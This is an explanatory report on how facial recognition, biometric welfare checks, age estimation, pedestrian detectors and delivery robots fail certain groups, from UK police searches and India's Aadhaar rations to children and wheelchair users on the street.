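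Inspectors found that the problem went beyond one force. Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's coverage, quotes the November 2026 report by His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary. Some investigators "didn't know that RFR [retrospective facial recognition] results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some checked too little before acting on a match, which led to inappropriate action in a small number of cases. Users had also uploaded blurred probe images and pictures with several faces, and forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted.

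According to a parliamentary answer on Parallel Parliament's *Police* page, ministers had asked the inspectorate to look at whether the bias had affected anyone. The published accounts of the findings describe a risk of wrongful arrest but don't give the number of people affected, which would be hard to establish because police don't always log their searches. The missing logs also make it less reassuring that, as of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database. A force that doesn't record why someone became a suspect may never discover that a search led to a wrongful arrest.

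In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests after false matches by March 2026, mostly of Black people. One of those arrested, Christopher Gatlin, spent 17 months in jail for an assault he didn't commit. Nobody can calculate an error rate from this count without knowing how many searches police made.

### When correct matches are unequal

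Police also use *live* face recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. Here, a false match affects the passer-by, whom an officer may stop within seconds. Watchlists are much shorter than the national database. The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* describes how the National Physical Laboratory tested one live system, Corsight's Apollo 4, with watchlists of 1,800 and 18,000 photographs.

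Essex Police commissioned researchers at the University of Cambridge to test its live cameras in Chelmsford. The researchers had 188 actors, some of them on a watchlist, walk past police vans. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the system recognised about half of those on the list. It correctly recognised men more often than women, and Black people significantly more often than people from other ethnic groups.

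Correctly recognising one group more often than another can expose wanted people in that group to a higher risk of arrest. Suppose that 100 Black and 100 white people on a watchlist walk past cameras, which recognise 60 of the Black people and 45 of the white people. All 105 matches are correct, but the Black suspects are a third more likely to face arrest for the same conduct. Matt Bland, one of the Cambridge researchers, made this point and called for further investigation. Arrests also add photographs to the custody database, which increases the number of faces that later searches could wrongly match.

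A reasonable reply to the charge of unfairness is that the police had grounds to look for all 200 people, and none of them had a right to be missed. Making the cameras worse at recognising Black suspects would equalise the rates without protecting anyone innocent, so it would be better to find more of the other suspects. It is also hard to predict from other systems which group a system will miss most often. At a threshold of 0.9, Cognitec's software was worst at finding Black people in the national database test, the opposite of the Essex result.

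The Essex study also found six false matches. Four involved Black actors, although only one actor in four was Black. The researchers thought this was unlikely to be due to chance alone. If each false match had a one-in-four chance of involving a Black actor, four or more out of six would happen about 4% of the time. Three or more would happen about 17% of the time, so the conclusion depends heavily on one false match.

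Essex Police paused its face recognition cameras over the possible bias, according to the ICO, the data regulator, in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). The force later said it had worked with the supplier and revised its procedures, and was ready to start again. Essex Police's *LFR understanding the results* (2026) cites the National Physical Laboratory's finding of no statistically significant bias at thresholds of 55, 60 and 65. In that test, too, Black men were the group most often matched correctly, but the difference could have been due to chance. The two studies therefore found a difference in the same direction, but disagree on whether the evidence is strong enough to rule out chance.

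A live system's threshold can matter as much as the choice of software. The laboratory found settings with no significant differences between groups for the NEC system used by London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reported that at lower thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56, false matches increased and became significantly unbalanced by race.

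### What police gain

The strongest figures in favour of police face recognition come from live cameras in London. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that the Metropolitan Police's live systems produced 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which 2,067 were correct, and that police made 962 arrests. About one alert in 208 was wrong. The Home Office reports more than 1,300 arrests in London between January 2024 and September 2025, of people wanted for crimes including rape, domestic abuse and burglary.

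In a pilot in Croydon, south London, the police reported one false alert after scanning almost half a million faces. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* points out that the police had not released the full evaluation, so outsiders couldn't check the claim. A very low error rate per face is plausible because a short watchlist offers few opportunities for error. But most passers-by aren't on any watchlist, so the rate per face would look small even if many alerts were wrong. The error rate per alert is a better guide to what happens when officers stop somebody. Neither rate shows whether the errors fall mainly on one group.

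Police argue that retrospective searches can identify suspects more quickly and help name missing or dead people when other methods fail. In Home Office tests, the 2021 upgrade returned seven times as many correct matches as the previous version, according to Wilding and Boffey. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reported that the police inspectorate told forces in 2025 to "fully exploit" the searches and to run one before closing an investigation. A missed match can also harm people if it leaves a burglar or rapist free to offend again.

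This is a good argument for using the technology, but a weaker one for using old software at a lenient threshold. With Cognitec's system, police had to choose between losing genuine matches and accepting many more false ones for some groups. In the Idemia test, one setting avoided both problems, at least on good photographs.

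## Who is wrongly refused when access depends on a fingerprint or face scan?

People whose fingers or faces have changed since they registered are at particular risk of being wrongly refused. They include manual workers and older people with worn fingerprints, pregnant women, and people with injuries or medical conditions. India runs the largest system of this kind, and many people there have lost food rations after biometric checks were introduced. But some of them lost their rations because they did not have a phone or their name was misspelled, which better recognition would not fix.

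### Why the genuine person usually suffers

A police search of millions of photographs has millions of chances to produce a false match. Verification checks a new scan against a single record, so it can produce a false match only when someone claims another person's identity. Most people who scan a finger at a ration shop are who they say they are, so that error is rarely possible there.

Suppose a system wrongly rejects 2% of genuine users and wrongly accepts 0.1% of impostors. In a million attempts, 1,000 of them by impostors, it will turn away 19,980 genuine users and let in one impostor. A bank might accept that balance if one impostor could empty an account, but it is harder to defend when the scan controls access to a monthly rice ration.

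A false rejection rate doesn't measure how many different people a system wrongly turns away. If 100 million people each use it once a month and it wrongly rejects 2% of attempts, there are two million refusals a month. The same two million people could be refused every month, or the refusals could be spread across many more people over time.

| | Failures happen at random | The same people fail every month |
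| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusals in a year | 24 million | 24 million |
| People refused at least once | 21.5 million | 2 million |
| People refused all 12 times | Almost none | 2 million |

Far fewer people are in the second column, but they never get through. If failures are random, a second attempt cuts the two million monthly refusals to 40,000, but someone whose fingerprints have worn away will probably fail again.

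Policy Circle's *Aadhaar authentication failures trigger an invisible exclusion crisis* counts each failed attempt as a different person. It reports 20.3 million failures a month among 312 million attempts in India, and concludes that they affect more people than live in Delhi and Mumbai combined, but some of those failures must be the same people trying again. Its 6.5% failure rate is also unreliable, because the article elsewhere puts biometric checks at 96 million a day, which would be nearly 3 billion a month rather than 312 million.

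People lose a benefit only if the fallback also fails. If staff serve 95% of the two million by some other route, 100,000 people go without the benefit, but that number rises to a million if staff serve only half.

### Fingers and faces that no longer match

Fingerprint software compares the places where ridges end or split. Age and manual work wear the ridges down, leaving the scanner less to compare. *Failure of Biometric Authentication* (2022), from India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, lists this wear among the causes of failure, along with badly placed fingers and network errors. In The Wire's *Digital exclusion*, a ration dealer in the eastern state of Jharkhand says he sees several failures every month, especially among village elders who have walked miles through the forest. He rubs sanitiser on their hands and tries each finger in turn.

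Eye scans are the usual alternative, but members of a parliamentary committee warned that older people's irises can also stop matching their records, according to Biometric Update's *High rates of Aadhaar biometric verification failure leads to UIDAI scrutiny*.

Some people have no fingerprints to scan. The Marathi newspaper Deshonnati describes a 70-year-old man in Maharashtra who lost fingers to leprosy and then faced biometric checks for welfare. Gajbhiye reports in *Latur* that a 2026 debt-relief scheme in the same state has a special procedure for elderly farmers and others whose fingerprints cannot be recorded.

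Face scans avoid the problem of worn fingerprints, but NIST links missed matches to poor lighting and cameras set at the wrong height. An underexposed photo of dark skin contains less detail, and a camera far below a tall person's eyes changes the apparent shape of the jaw and nose.

Injury, surgery, illness or pregnancy can change a face enough that even a perfect photograph gets a low match score. A new reference photograph may solve the problem for someone with a permanent scar, but not for someone whose face is still changing. NIST's figures don't show how often this happens, because NIST measures false rejections by comparing airport entry photographs with good portraits, and its summary table groups people by region of birth, not by medical condition.

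### Aadhaar's failure rate

Aadhaar, India's national identity system, gives each resident who enrols a 12-digit number tied to fingerprints, iris scans and a photograph. By March 2026 it had about 1.34 billion living holders and had completed more than 170 billion authentications, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Aadhaar is the world's largest biometric identity system* (2026). The authentication total includes checks by one-time password sent to the holder's phone.

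Official failure rates are scarce. In 2018 the head of the Aadhaar authority told India's Supreme Court that 12% of authentications for government services failed, up from 3.6% in 2013, according to Biometric Update's *Aadhaar authentication rate falls to 88 percent*. Success rates at banks and telecom companies improved over the same period. The difference might come from their customers, who are probably younger and richer, or from better scanners and connections.

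In 2022 an opposition MP asked what the government was doing about a failure rate of over 18%. The minister acknowledged that failures occur but didn't confirm or correct the figure. Three years later another MP asked whether anyone had surveyed how many genuine beneficiaries the checks exclude. The reply, in the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Issues in Biometric Verification of Aadhaar Cards* (2025), mentions no survey. It says the law forbids organisations from denying a service to someone who can't complete Aadhaar authentication, and requires them to tell people about other ways to identify themselves. If every shop complied, people whose scans failed would be delayed but would still get their food.

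### The Jharkhand trial

The best evidence on how biometric checks affect a welfare programme comes from Jharkhand's ration shops, which sell subsidised grain. For *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) worked with the state government to randomise the order in which 132 sub-districts, with about 15 million beneficiaries, began requiring a biometric check. They compared households in sub-districts that started early with households in those that had not yet started.

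| Outcome | Effect of the biometric check |
| --- | --- |
| Leakage (grain that never reaches the households entitled to it) | No measurable fall |
| Average household's cost of collecting rations | Up about 17%, or a few rupees a month |
| Value of rations received by households that had not linked Aadhaar to their ration card | Down about 10% |

A fingerprint can prove that a customer came to the shop, but not how much grain the customer took home. A dealer can scan a woman's finger, record 25 kg and give her only 20 kg. If dealers steal mostly this way, rather than by inventing customers, fingerprint checks will do little to reduce leakage.

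In 2017 the state began using the transaction records to decide how much grain to send each shop. If a shop had received 1,000 kg and recorded sales of 800 kg, it should still have had 200 kg, so the state would send 200 kg less next time. This made theft harder to hide, and leakage fell sharply. But a dealer who had already sold the missing 200 kg elsewhere now had too little for his or her customers, and some of them got less food.

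Muralidharan and colleagues conclude that corruption fell during the reforms, and that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point. In Ideas for India's *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, the economist Jean Drèze and co-authors object that summaries of the study wrongly implied there was experimental evidence that biometric checks reduced leakage.

They are right about the randomised part, which found no reduction in leakage. The evidence that leakage fell comes from the later change in grain deliveries, which the state did not randomise. Leakage fell sharply just as deliveries changed, which is good evidence of an effect, though weaker than a trial because something else may have changed at the same time. The timing also suggests that the state saved grain by using records to control supply, and that fingerprint checks alone would not have saved it.

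### Failed scans and unlinked records

The 1.5 to 2 million people in Jharkhand were not all victims of bad recognition. The trial found its clearest losses among households that had never linked their Aadhaar number to their ration card. Before a scan can fail, several other things have to work:

| What has to work | What can go wrong | Would better recognition help? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The link between Aadhaar and the welfare record | A missing number or a name spelled two ways | No |
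| The one-time password | The registered phone is lost or with a relative | No |
| The connection | No signal, or the server is down | No |
| The scan | A worn finger or a changed face | Yes |

Bad records can exclude people on a large scale. Policy Circle estimates that officials have cancelled 30 million ration cards because of failed links, but gives no source. The Rainforest Journalism Fund describes a girl called Ruhi whose exclusion from a nutrition programme began with a problem over her birth certificate, not with a scan.

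The two kinds of failure often affect the same person. For *AI Facial Recognition Is Denying Food To Pregnant Women Across India*, Rizwan (2026) interviewed a 26-year-old mother in Jharkhand whose face no longer matched a photograph taken when she was 18. The phone that receives her one-time passwords is with her husband, who works on a building site in Delhi. Neither perfect face recognition nor a new phone would have solved both problems.

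### Face checks for food

The Indian government presents face recognition as an answer to worn fingerprints. In its 2025 reply, the ministry called it "especially beneficial" for senior citizens and manual labourers. Face checks have spread, most visibly in a programme that gives take-home food rations to young children, pregnant women and nursing mothers. The government tested the checks in that programme in August 2024, made them optional nationwide that December and made them compulsory in July 2025, according to New Kerala. Down To Earth's *Mandatory facial recognition for women’s nutrition scheme sparks fears of exclusion* reported that workers warned at the time that people would miss rations.

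By June 2026, 97.87% of 43.7 million eligible people had completed the identity check and face match, leaving 932,322 unmatched, according to official figures in South First's *Poshan Tracker* (2026). Two MPs had asked how many people received their food late or not at all because of the system. The ministry gave no number, so it is unclear whether the unmatched people collected food in some other way or went without.

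The 97.87% counts everyone who eventually matched, even after ten attempts, and leaves out anyone no longer on the list, so it does not measure the accuracy of the face recognition. Some workers told Rizwan that supervisors had instructed them to remove women who repeatedly failed the scan and replace them with others who could pass. Suppose a centre has 100 people on its list and 90 match. If the worker deletes eight of the ten who didn't, the match rate rises to 90 out of 92, or 97.8%, although the software has not improved and eight people have lost their food.

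The ministry's figures can't show how often this happens. It reported 47.3 million eligible people at the end of 2025 and 43.7 million six months later, but it may have counted them differently, and children also leave the programme as they grow older.

Differences between states suggest that the software doesn't cause much of the problem. In Kerala, 9.1% of beneficiaries were unmatched, compared with 0.06% in neighbouring Karnataka. Faces can't differ that much across a state border, so administration, connections or record-keeping probably explain most of the gap. The lowest match rates were in three north-eastern states: 75% in Arunachal Pradesh, 79% in Sikkim and 89% in Nagaland. These states have difficult terrain, and many of their people also look different from most other Indians. Either could be the cause, and the published figures aren't enough to tell which.

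Critics also overstate what the figures show. Rizwan writes that nearly half of eligible beneficiaries "had been locked out" at the end of 2025, because only 52.7% had received rations through face recognition. But the underlying counts, also given in Deccan Herald's *2.79 crore Anganwadi kids avail benefits of take home ration scheme*, are 27.9 million out of 47.3 million, or 59%. Not everyone else had failed a scan, since Rizwan also reports that many centres in Jharkhand had received no food for two months.

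The interviews are better evidence of how face checks fail. At a centre in Bihar, Rizwan watched a worker spend nearly ten minutes trying to scan one woman's face, moving her towards the light and asking her to take off her headscarf. Three pregnant women and five nursing mothers had lost their places there because their faces no longer matched old Aadhaar photographs. Another woman in Bihar, nine months pregnant and anaemic, had gone four months without rations. She had twice travelled four kilometres to update her photograph, but the server was down both times, and she expected her face to change again after the birth.

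Della Lena and Crispino interviewed seven staff in a tribal district of Andhra Pradesh for *In Andhra’s tribal Anganwadis, digital apps are adding to workers’ burdens*. The main obstacles there were instead missing phones, passwords and signal. One worker travels up to 3 km to find a connection. Neither set of interviews shows how common each problem is, because the reporters did not choose the centres at random.

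Rizwan also reports that the app contains ML Kit, free Google software that can find a face in a picture but, according to Google, can't identify the person. This doesn't show that Google's software decides who gets food, as Rizwan concludes, because the app could use another program to compare the face with the Aadhaar photograph. But the ministry has not disclosed whether anyone tested the whole system on pregnant women before it became compulsory.

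There are some safeguards. The ministry says that workers can match faces offline, that a woman who can't attend may nominate someone to collect her food, and that each person needs to complete the Aadhaar match only once. But workers told Rizwan that women who stay away from later scans still disappear from the list. Since February 2026, pregnant and nursing women have been able to use another identity document if a supervisor approves it.

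### The government's case for savings

The government argues that these checks stop people from claiming twice and remove "ghosts", invented beneficiaries whose food somebody else takes. The Ministry of Women and Child Development's *Digital Technologies in ICDS Scheme* (2025) says face recognition ensures food goes only to registered beneficiaries. The Press Information Bureau points out that centres previously kept 11 paper registers and had no way to authenticate anyone. A dishonest worker could have recorded rations for children who didn't exist.

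Neither source gives a figure for the savings, and the ministry has not published the number of false claims prevented. The economist Reetika Khera told Rizwan that there is also no rigorous evidence of how much food goes missing. Any future estimate will need care, because removing a real mother from the list saves as much money as removing a fake name. If a state removes 1,000 names and 200 belong to real people, a fifth of the "savings" comes from food those people should have received.

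Jharkhand's experience suggests that the checks will reduce leakage only if the government also uses them to control supply. This may already be happening, as one supervisor told nutrition workers that future deliveries would depend on how many people had passed the face check. Such a policy could expose theft, but when a woman failed the scan, her whole centre would get less food.

Indian policy moved in both directions in autumn 2026:

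- From 1 October, households needed a biometric check to buy subsidised cooking gas, according to Burt (2026), in *Aadhaar biometrics rule for subsidies effectively makes India’s digital ID mandatory*.
- The Aadhaar authority launched face authentication for ordinary grain rations at about the same time, as the Hindi newspaper Patrika reported.
- Two weeks later the social justice ministry said that people could receive benefits from its schemes without Aadhaar, according to Patrika's *आधार के बिना भी मिलेगा योजना का लाभ* (2026).
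- On 30 October another minister said that Aadhaar would no longer be the basis for government schemes at all.

That minister wants to use voter cards instead, which don't depend on fingerprints but are useless to anyone whose name is no longer on the voter rolls. Governance Now's *The hidden cost of voter-ID link with welfare* (2026) warns that a recent revision removed about 130 million names, many of them belonging to Muslims, women and poor people.

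### A courier who failed his selfie check

Delivery and taxi apps ask workers for selfies to stop them from lending or selling their accounts. Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier, began working for Uber Eats in Britain in November 2019. Uber's check used Microsoft software to compare his selfies with his profile picture. According to the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which helped to fund his discrimination claim, the app asked for selfies more and more often, and Uber removed him in 2021 after a failed check, citing "continued mismatches". Uber later settled the claim, but denied that automated face verification was the reason he lost access.

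The case shows how much harm a false rejection can do when someone must pass the check to earn a living. It doesn't establish how often Uber's software rejected Black couriers, which would require its error rates by skin tone. *Gender Shades* doesn't provide those rates, because it tested a Microsoft product that labelled faces as male or female, not one that checked identity. Couriers also take selfies at night and in the rain, so poor photographs may cause some failures.

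### Faces that the camera doesn't accept

Some people fail an identity check before the software compares their face with a stored record. The software typically has to find a face in the picture and determine whether the picture is good enough first, and it may require the person to blink or turn to prove they aren't a photograph. Software trained mostly on typical faces may not find the face of someone with a facial difference. India's nutrition app tells women to keep their face straight and blink once, which a woman with facial paralysis may be unable to do.

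In October 2025 *WIRED* reported that face scans had shut out several people with facial differences. One was Autumn Gardiner, who has Freeman-Sheldon syndrome, a genetic condition that affects the muscles of the face. When she went to a Connecticut licensing office to change her name after getting married, the system rejected one photograph after another.

These accounts come from people who chose to speak to a reporter, so they don't give a failure rate. Ordinary test results may not give one either, because some testers count only completed comparisons. If a system finds no face for 10 of 1,000 people and wrongly rejects 10 of the other 990, such a tester will report a false rejection rate of about 1%, although 2% of the people were shut out. Most of those shut out who have facial differences may be among the 10 the tester didn't count.

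### Too young for the software

Age estimation software guesses a person's age from a photograph without identifying them. It has become more important since December 2025, when Australia barred children under 16 from holding accounts on major social media platforms, because a face scan is one way to check a user's age. A false rejection happens when the software wrongly estimates that someone is under the age limit.

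NIST also tests this software, and *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) includes a "Challenge 25" test, in which people must be judged over 25 to pass an age limit of 18. The main error is judging a child aged 14 to 17 to be over 25. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the German company Dermalog had the lowest rate of this error in May 2026, at 1.7%. The wide margin keeps most children out, but a 21-year-old has to prove their age in some other way even if the software estimates it perfectly.

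Errors still differ between groups, though Biometric Update reports that the gaps are shrinking in the newest software. Entrust's Onfido algorithm wrongly judged 6.0% of females and 12.8% of males to be too young, among the lowest rates so far. Innovatrics reduced its average error in estimating the ages of East African men and women to less than 3.5 years, the threshold above which NIST marks a result in yellow.

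An average error of 3.5 years matters a great deal near the age limit. The table assumes a limit of 16 with no margin, and errors of that average size that follow a bell curve. In the last two columns, every guess for a group is also shifted by two years.

| True age | Refused, if guesses are right on average | Refused, if guesses are 2 years too low | Refused, if guesses are 2 years too high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
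| 17 | 41% | 59% | 25% |
| 20 | 18% | 32% | 9% |
| 25 | 2% | 6% | 0.6% |

The groups in the last two columns have the same average error because that measure doesn't distinguish guesses that are too high from guesses that are too low. Yet 20-year-olds in one group are almost four times as likely to be refused as those in the other, where younger children will also find it easier to get in. Hanaoka and colleagues therefore report both the size and direction of the error for each group. A refused 20-year-old can usually show a driving licence or passport, but a 16-year-old is less likely to have one.

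## How do driverless vehicles and smart-city sensors treat people they were not trained on?

Driverless cars appear to injure fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, but nobody has established this for disabled pedestrians. In published tests, camera software misses children much more often than adults, while differences by skin tone are small and inconsistent. Several of the main driving data sets don't record who uses a wheelchair, so researchers can't calculate an error rate for wheelchair users from them. Delivery robots have blocked or collided with disabled people on sidewalks, and the operators have blamed maps and motion prediction.

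### From sensor to action

A driverless car repeats four steps many times a second, and an unusual pedestrian can cause trouble at any of them.

| Step | What the software does | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detect | Finds objects in the sensor data | A child takes up too little of the picture |
| Classify | Gives each object a label | No label fits a woman pushing a bicycle |
| Predict | Estimates where each object will go | A wheelchair user travels backwards |
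| Decide | Chooses a speed and path | The plan assumes that a pedestrian can step aside |

Software that detects a pedestrian can still fail to classify her correctly or predict her path. Before the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg, Uber's software detected her but kept changing how it classified her. Federal investigators found that each change made the software discard its record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict her path.

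The simplest way to predict movement is to assume that it will continue unchanged:

future position = current position + velocity × time.

Software that infers a person's direction of travel from the way they face will make the wrong prediction for someone who travels backwards, like Treviranus's friend. At 1.2 metres per second, a person travels 3.6 metres in three seconds, about the width of a traffic lane, so a prediction in the opposite direction will be wrong by 7.2 metres. Measuring velocity directly avoids this error. The software may not assign low confidence to the wrong prediction, since models are often confident about unfamiliar inputs.

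### Children, skin tone and darkness

*Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street photographs from four collections. Two people independently labelled the pedestrians' sex and whether they were adults or children, and the researchers used existing skin-tone labels for one collection. The study excluded people who were very small in the picture or mostly hidden. A pedestrian counted as detected if the detector's box and the correct box overlapped by more than half of the total area the two boxes covered.

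The researchers later revised the paper and retitled it *Bias Behind the Wheel*. The table gives the revised percentages of pedestrians missed, averaged over the eight detectors.

| Pedestrians | All pictures | Day | Night |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adults | 23.8 | 18.8 | 37.7 |
| Children | 43.9 | 41.3 | 63.2 |
| Men | 20.3 | 17.2 | 33.2 |
| Women | 21.5 | 17.3 | 36.6 |
| Lighter-skinned people | 30.2 | 27.3 | 47.2 |
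| Darker-skinned people | 29.7 | 27.2 | 44.0 |

All eight detectors missed children significantly more often than adults. Better detectors missed fewer of both, but the ratio of the children's miss rate to the adults' was higher. The weakest detector missed 45% of adults and 61% of children, while one of the best missed 5% of adults and 27% of children. Switching from the first to the second would protect many more children, but a child would then be about five times as likely as an adult to go undetected.

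Li and colleagues suggest that children are harder to detect because they look smaller. A person's height in an image is proportional to their real height divided by their distance from the camera, so a 1.1-metre child at 26 metres looks as tall as a 1.7-metre adult at 40 metres. If a car first detects people when they appear that tall and needs 21 metres to stop, it has 19 metres to spare for the adult and 5 for the child. Comparing detection rates for children and adults who appear the same height would show whether size explains the whole gap.

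The original title reflected the paper's first version, in which detectors missed darker-skinned people 7.5 percentage points more often than lighter-skinned people. In the revision, the average difference was 0.4 points in the opposite direction and was not significant. Three detectors showed a significant difference, and all three missed lighter-skinned people more often. According to Planetizen's *Study*, an earlier study found that detection was five percentage points less accurate for darker-skinned people, even after accounting for time of day and partly hidden pedestrians. The evidence doesn't support a confident claim in either direction. Skin color may matter less in pedestrian detection than in face recognition because little skin is visible on a distant, clothed pedestrian.

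Darkness made detection worse for every group. It also created a gap between men and women, with six of the eight detectors missing women significantly more often than men at night. The percentages imply that the night pictures contained only about 71 children and 119 people labelled as having darker skin, so the figures for these groups are less certain.

### Legs, side views and wheelchairs

A person's pose also affects detection. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors, including three versions of the newer YOLOv12, on 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities. The detectors tended to miss people seen from the side and people with straight, parallel legs. Side views matter especially because people crossing in front of a car usually appear that way.

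In one study, hiding a person's lower body reduced detection more than hiding their head or upper body. This could be a problem for wheelchair users, whose legs are bent and may be partly behind the chair's frame. But the study didn't test wheelchair users, and the look of a wheelchair might also make its user easier to detect.

Measuring how often a pedestrian detector misses wheelchair users requires images that label them. *PMMA* (Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the driving data sets KITTI, Cityscapes and Waymo Open have a category for pedestrians but don't separate those who use mobility aids. Another driving data set, nuScenes, has a separate label for pedestrians in wheelchairs.

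Liu and colleagues made a collection of more than 28,000 images that show people with wheelchairs, walkers and canes. They trained seven detectors to sort people into nine categories, such as cane users and people pushing an empty wheelchair. The best detector scored 49.5% on a standard measure that combines finding people, drawing accurate boxes around them and choosing the right category. A detector loses marks for labelling a wheelchair user as a walker user, though a car might respond correctly to either label, so the score doesn't mean that the best detector missed half the people.

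The new collection is a limited substitute for pictures of disabled people. The volunteers were graduate students who took turns using three wheelchairs, two walkers and two canes in a Montreal car park on a single day. None of them normally used a mobility aid, so the pictures may miss much of what is unusual about how real users move. The cameras were on poles four metres high, so their view is closer to a smart-city sensor's than to a car's.

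### From a missed picture to a collision

A detector that misses 27% of children in photographs won't cause a car to hit 27% of children, because the car takes many pictures of each child as it approaches. If each miss were independent, the chance of missing a child in five pictures in a row would be about 0.1%. But misses tend to repeat, because a child in a dark coat looks much the same from one picture to the next. The true chance of missing the child in all five pictures is therefore somewhere between 0.1% and 27%, and tests on single photographs can't measure it.

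The miss rate also depends on the confidence threshold above which the software counts a detection. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues raised this threshold from 0 to 0.75, one detector's miss rate rose from 7% to 61%, and another's from 1% to 11%. A carmaker can choose a low threshold to miss fewer people, but the car will then brake more often for pedestrians who aren't there.

Many driverless vehicles use lidar and radar as well as cameras. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and works in the dark because it supplies its own light. Radar uses radio waves and can measure speed directly. Skin tone should affect both sensors much less than it affects cameras, and both can detect an obstacle that the camera software has no category for. Camera tests therefore probably overstate the risk from vehicles with all three sensors, particularly at night. The tests are more relevant to cars that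 rely mainly on cameras, such as Tesla's.

Extra sensors help less with the later steps. Uber's car had lidar and radar when it killed Herzberg. Moura worries more about the algorithms that interpret sensor data than about the sensors, and notes that companies can keep those algorithms secret. Both detector studies tested models that researchers can download, so the error rates they found may differ greatly from those of the software in commercial vehicles.

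### Fewer injuries, but for whom?

The best evidence in favour of driverless cars comes from crashes on real roads. Researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reported in 2025 that its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same 56.7 million miles. Waymo has an interest in the result, but the reduction is large, and injuries are a more direct measure of safety than pedestrians missed in photographs.

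That average doesn't show how disabled pedestrians fared. Suppose human drivers would have injured 50 pedestrians over the distance a driverless fleet has travelled, and 2% of them would have been wheelchair users, which makes one expected injury to a wheelchair user. A fleet exactly as dangerous to wheelchair users as human drivers would still have a 37% chance of injuring none, so a perfect record over that distance would be weak evidence of their safety. Measuring their risk would also require crash reports that consistently record wheelchair use.

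John Kraemer and Connor Benton estimated in 2015 that American wheelchair users, in traffic driven by humans, were 36% more likely than other pedestrians to die in road crashes. A driverless fleet could widen this gap and still save wheelchair users' lives. If human drivers injure 10 walkers and 14 wheelchair users per million crossings, and driverless cars injure 1 and 5, wheelchair users go from 1.4 times the walkers' risk to 5 times, but both groups are safer. Someone whose movements the software consistently misreads could still be in more danger than before, and the average for wheelchair users would not show it.

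### Robots on the sidewalk

Delivery robots share the sidewalk with people who may be unable to get around them. In October 2019, Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair, was crossing a busy street when she found a Starship robot waiting on the curb ramp she needed. The university paused its trial within two hours of her complaint, according to The Pitt News' *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (2019).

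Starship apologised and blamed a mapping error, saying its robots were supposed to wait behind the ramp. The company also told The Spoon that its footage showed Ackerman "was able to access passage onto the sidewalk". This is consistent with Ackerman's account, quoted in an essay on sidewalk robots by the disability-rights lawyer Haben Girma, that she climbed the curb beside the ramp in a panic.

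Alisa Grishman, another wheelchair user in Pittsburgh, told Martines that a robot had blocked a ramp for three cycles of the traffic lights (*Pitt suspends delivery robots after wheelchair user reports safety hazard*, 2019). The robots that Ackerman and Grishman encountered may both have detected them correctly. If a robot's map marks the ramp as a place to wait, better recognition won't make it move unless its software also includes a rule to make way.

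Pittsburgh had required Starship to meet a local accessibility group before getting a permit, and Starship said it had tested its robots with Disability Rights UK and organisations for blind people. These steps evidently didn't prevent the mistake at this intersection. Starship didn't answer Martines's question about how many access complaints it had received, so outsiders can't tell how common such incidents were.

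Girma (2020) describes a similar encounter with a robot that stopped about a foot from her guide dog's nose. She waited for it to go around them, but it didn't move. Stopping is a sensible default for a robot that might otherwise hit somebody, but the person then has to find a way past.

The same default contributed to a collision in West Hollywood in September 2025. Mark Chaney, who has cerebral palsy, was riding a mobility scooter when a Serve Robotics robot repeatedly moved into his path and then braked. He ran into it while accelerating to get around it. Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025) quotes a statement from Serve that its system for predicting pedestrians' intentions and giving way had "instead caused the robot to impede their way". The robot then sensed someone nearby and stopped, which the company called its "fail-safe state".

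Serve's explanation suggests that the problem was in the prediction step, but it doesn't establish that the scooter confused the software. The robot might have done the same to anyone, since two people walking towards each other also sometimes dodge to the same side. But a person on foot can usually stop sooner or step over a curb. Serve expressed regret and promised improvements. Chaney asked the company to set up an accessibility council. He received death threats after his video spread online.

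Robots sometimes block sidewalks for reasons unrelated to how they perceive people. ABC7 San Francisco's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) reports that several Coco robots crowded a sidewalk in 2026 after what the company called a deployment error. The report mentions no disabled person, but a wheelchair user would have had more trouble getting past the robots than the runner who filmed them.

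Robots can also collect information that disabled people need. Fortune (2026) describes a partnership in which Coco shares data on sidewalk hazards with an app for blind users. Coco had to map obstacles for its own wheeled robots, and many of those obstacles also affect wheelchair users. Starship says that contacting disability organisations is one of its first steps in a new location (*Accessibility and Robot Delivery*, 2026).

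### Finding curb ramps

A map that wrongly shows a ramp can send a wheelchair user to a curb they can't climb. Deitz trained two models to find curb ramps in nine US urban areas, and the better one was 88% accurate overall. If a journey depends on ten of that model's results and errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 28%.

Accuracy varied from place to place, sometimes in ways Deitz could not predict. Deitz calls these unsystematic mistakes "outlier bias" and attributes them to AI's inability to handle context and exceptions. On this view, more data won't remove them, because developers don't know what to collect when each error has its own cause. If shade were causing the errors, they could collect more pictures of shaded ramps. Deitz proposes that people examine and describe individual errors, which is slow and subjective.

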